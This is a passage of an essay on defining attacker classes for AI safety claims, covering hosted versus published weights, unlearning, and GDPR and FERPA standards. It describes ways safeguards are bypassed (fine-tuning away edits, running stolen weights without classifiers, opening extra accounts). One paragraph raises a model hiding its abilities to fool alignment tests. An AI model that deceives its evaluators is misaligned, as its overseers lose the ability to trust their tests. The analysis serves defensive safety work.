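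These limits are real, but the developer has to count attempts across all users. If one attack prompt in 100,000 gets past an edit and attackers together send a million a day, about ten will succeed daily, and one person can post a working prompt for everyone else. A limit of 100 attempts per account does not hold an attacker to 100 attempts, because the attacker can easily open another account.

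Developers tend to describe these attackers by skill. Anthropic's card for the 5.1 models uses two levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, with some uncertainty, that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. These definitions cover who the attacker is and what counts as success, but a full adversary class also needs the attacker's access and budget.

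Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable is open to everyone and has stricter safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is available only to vetted people and organizations. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same arrangement for the 5.2 models. The safeguards include classifiers that can end a conversation or pass it to a less capable model. These safeguards can treat a vetted virologist and an anonymous user differently, whereas removing virology from the shared weights would remove it for both. But this protection is lost if someone steals the weights and runs them without the classifiers.

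The card also names the model itself as a possible adversary, since "a sufficiently clever model" trying to hide its intentions or abilities might fool the alignment assessment. A hosted model can therefore need two separate claims, one about its users and one about its tests. Neither supports the other, since a model may behave differently in tests even if an edit blocks every user's prompt.

### Published weights

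People who download a model can do everything a user can. They can also fine-tune it, change its activations, remove an edit that runs as a separate step, and use any data they can find. A developer who publishes weights should assume they will. A few steps of fine-tuning have often reversed an edit, and no contract or rate limit stops someone from trying thousands of settings on their own hardware.

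Tools for reading models also spread quickly. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained versions of their activation reader for popular open models, so anyone can now get a rough text description of what an activation contains. An edit tested only against probes from a few years ago has not been tested against this kind of tool.

No edit can make a capability impossible to obtain, because an attacker with enough money could train a new model from scratch. A safety claim therefore has to be about how much money releasing the edited model saves the attacker. Suppose it costs $200 to restore dangerous knowledge to the edited model and $150 to teach the same knowledge to another public model. The release then saves the attacker no money. If the cheapest alternative instead costs $50,000, the release saves the attacker $49,800, even if the edit passes every test with prompts.

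The comparison can change even if the edited model doesn't. Another developer might release a model that already contains the knowledge, which would make the edited one less useful to attackers, or someone might publish a dataset that makes the knowledge much easier to restore.

### When a weaker class is enough

Stronger protection usually has drawbacks. In their tests of edited image generators, Lu and colleagues found that more thorough erasure did more damage to unrelated concepts. In Anthropic's *Persona vectors*, steering a finished model away from unwanted traits such as sycophancy worked but made the model less intelligent. Safeguards outside the model have drawbacks too. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin in cybersecurity for Fable 5.1 and accepts that its classifiers will block some harmless requests.

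A weaker adversary class can also be more realistic. If a company uses an edit only to stop its own frozen classifier from relying on gender, an attacker who retrains the network is irrelevant. Requiring the edit to survive that attacker would make the classifier perform worse without protecting anyone.

EU privacy law sets a similar standard. Under recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether someone is identifiable depends on "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify them. The relevant factors include cost, time, the technology available and its development. The test covers people other than the data holder, but it doesn't require protection against an attacker with unlimited resources. In December 2024 the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, applied this test to AI models and advised that a model is anonymous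 only if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of getting such data through queries, is insignificant given those means.

FERPA, the US law on student records, defines a narrower class of adversary. Its regulations cover information that would let "a reasonable person in the school community" who has no personal knowledge of the relevant circumstances identify a student with reasonable certainty. Excluding personal knowledge is fair to schools, which cannot know what each student has told a roommate, but it gives less protection to a student whose roommate is the attacker. The regulations partly address this by also covering information requested by someone who the school reasonably believes already knows which student it concerns.

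The exclusion does not cover public information. Cohen's attack on the EdX data used LinkedIn profiles, so it did not require knowing the students personally. A data holder who relies on the FERPA standard still has to consider what strangers can look up.

Neither standard fits dangerous knowledge well. A school can reasonably ignore an attack that would take months of work to reveal one student's grade, but if the same work could help someone build a biological weapon, the developer has to take the attack seriously even when it is unlikely to succeed, because success could kill many people.

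### When to assume a stronger class

The main reason to assume a stronger attacker is that many releases are permanent. Anthropic can change the safeguards on a hosted model after release. A developer who publishes weights can replace the file on its website but not the copies on other people's computers. Harvard and MIT likewise could not replace the copies of the EdX records that other people already had.

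A permanent release has to withstand future attacks as well as present ones. In 2007, in guidance on the law that preceded the GDPR, EU privacy regulators advised anyone planning to keep data for ten years to consider whether identification might become possible in the ninth. Published weights have no planned end date, so "reasonably likely" attacks on them include methods that nobody has invented yet.

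Outside data also accumulates. An unlearned model's answers may reveal nothing about a patient today, but they could later do so when combined with a fact from an interview or a leaked database.

Not every edit needs the strongest adversary class. A developer that can enforce limits on access and withdraw the model when an attack appears can reasonably make a narrower claim and monitor for failures. A developer that can do neither should assume from the start that attackers can fine-tune the model and use outside data. If the evidence supports only a weaker claim, the developer should publish that claim with its limits and not use it to justify releasing the weights.

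### A claim with all five parts

A developer who publishes an unlearned model could state the attack budget up to which its safety claim holds. The budget does not restrain anyone, but it lets readers ask who is able to exceed it.

> After unlearning of topic T, these public weights give no significant advantage to an attacker who knows how the edit works and has all public information about T, but has no copy of the unedited model. The attacker can read and change every weight and activation, and may run any program, including further training, using up to 2,000 hours on one data-centre graphics processor and 300 million tokens of training text. An advantage is significant if the attack scores at least 5 percentage points higher on 1,000 unseen questions about T than the same attack does on a reference model trained without T. This claim has not been proven. It rests on failed attacks by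 three outside teams, who knew the method and chose their own attacks. The same teams recovered knowledge that the developer had hidden in a separate test model.
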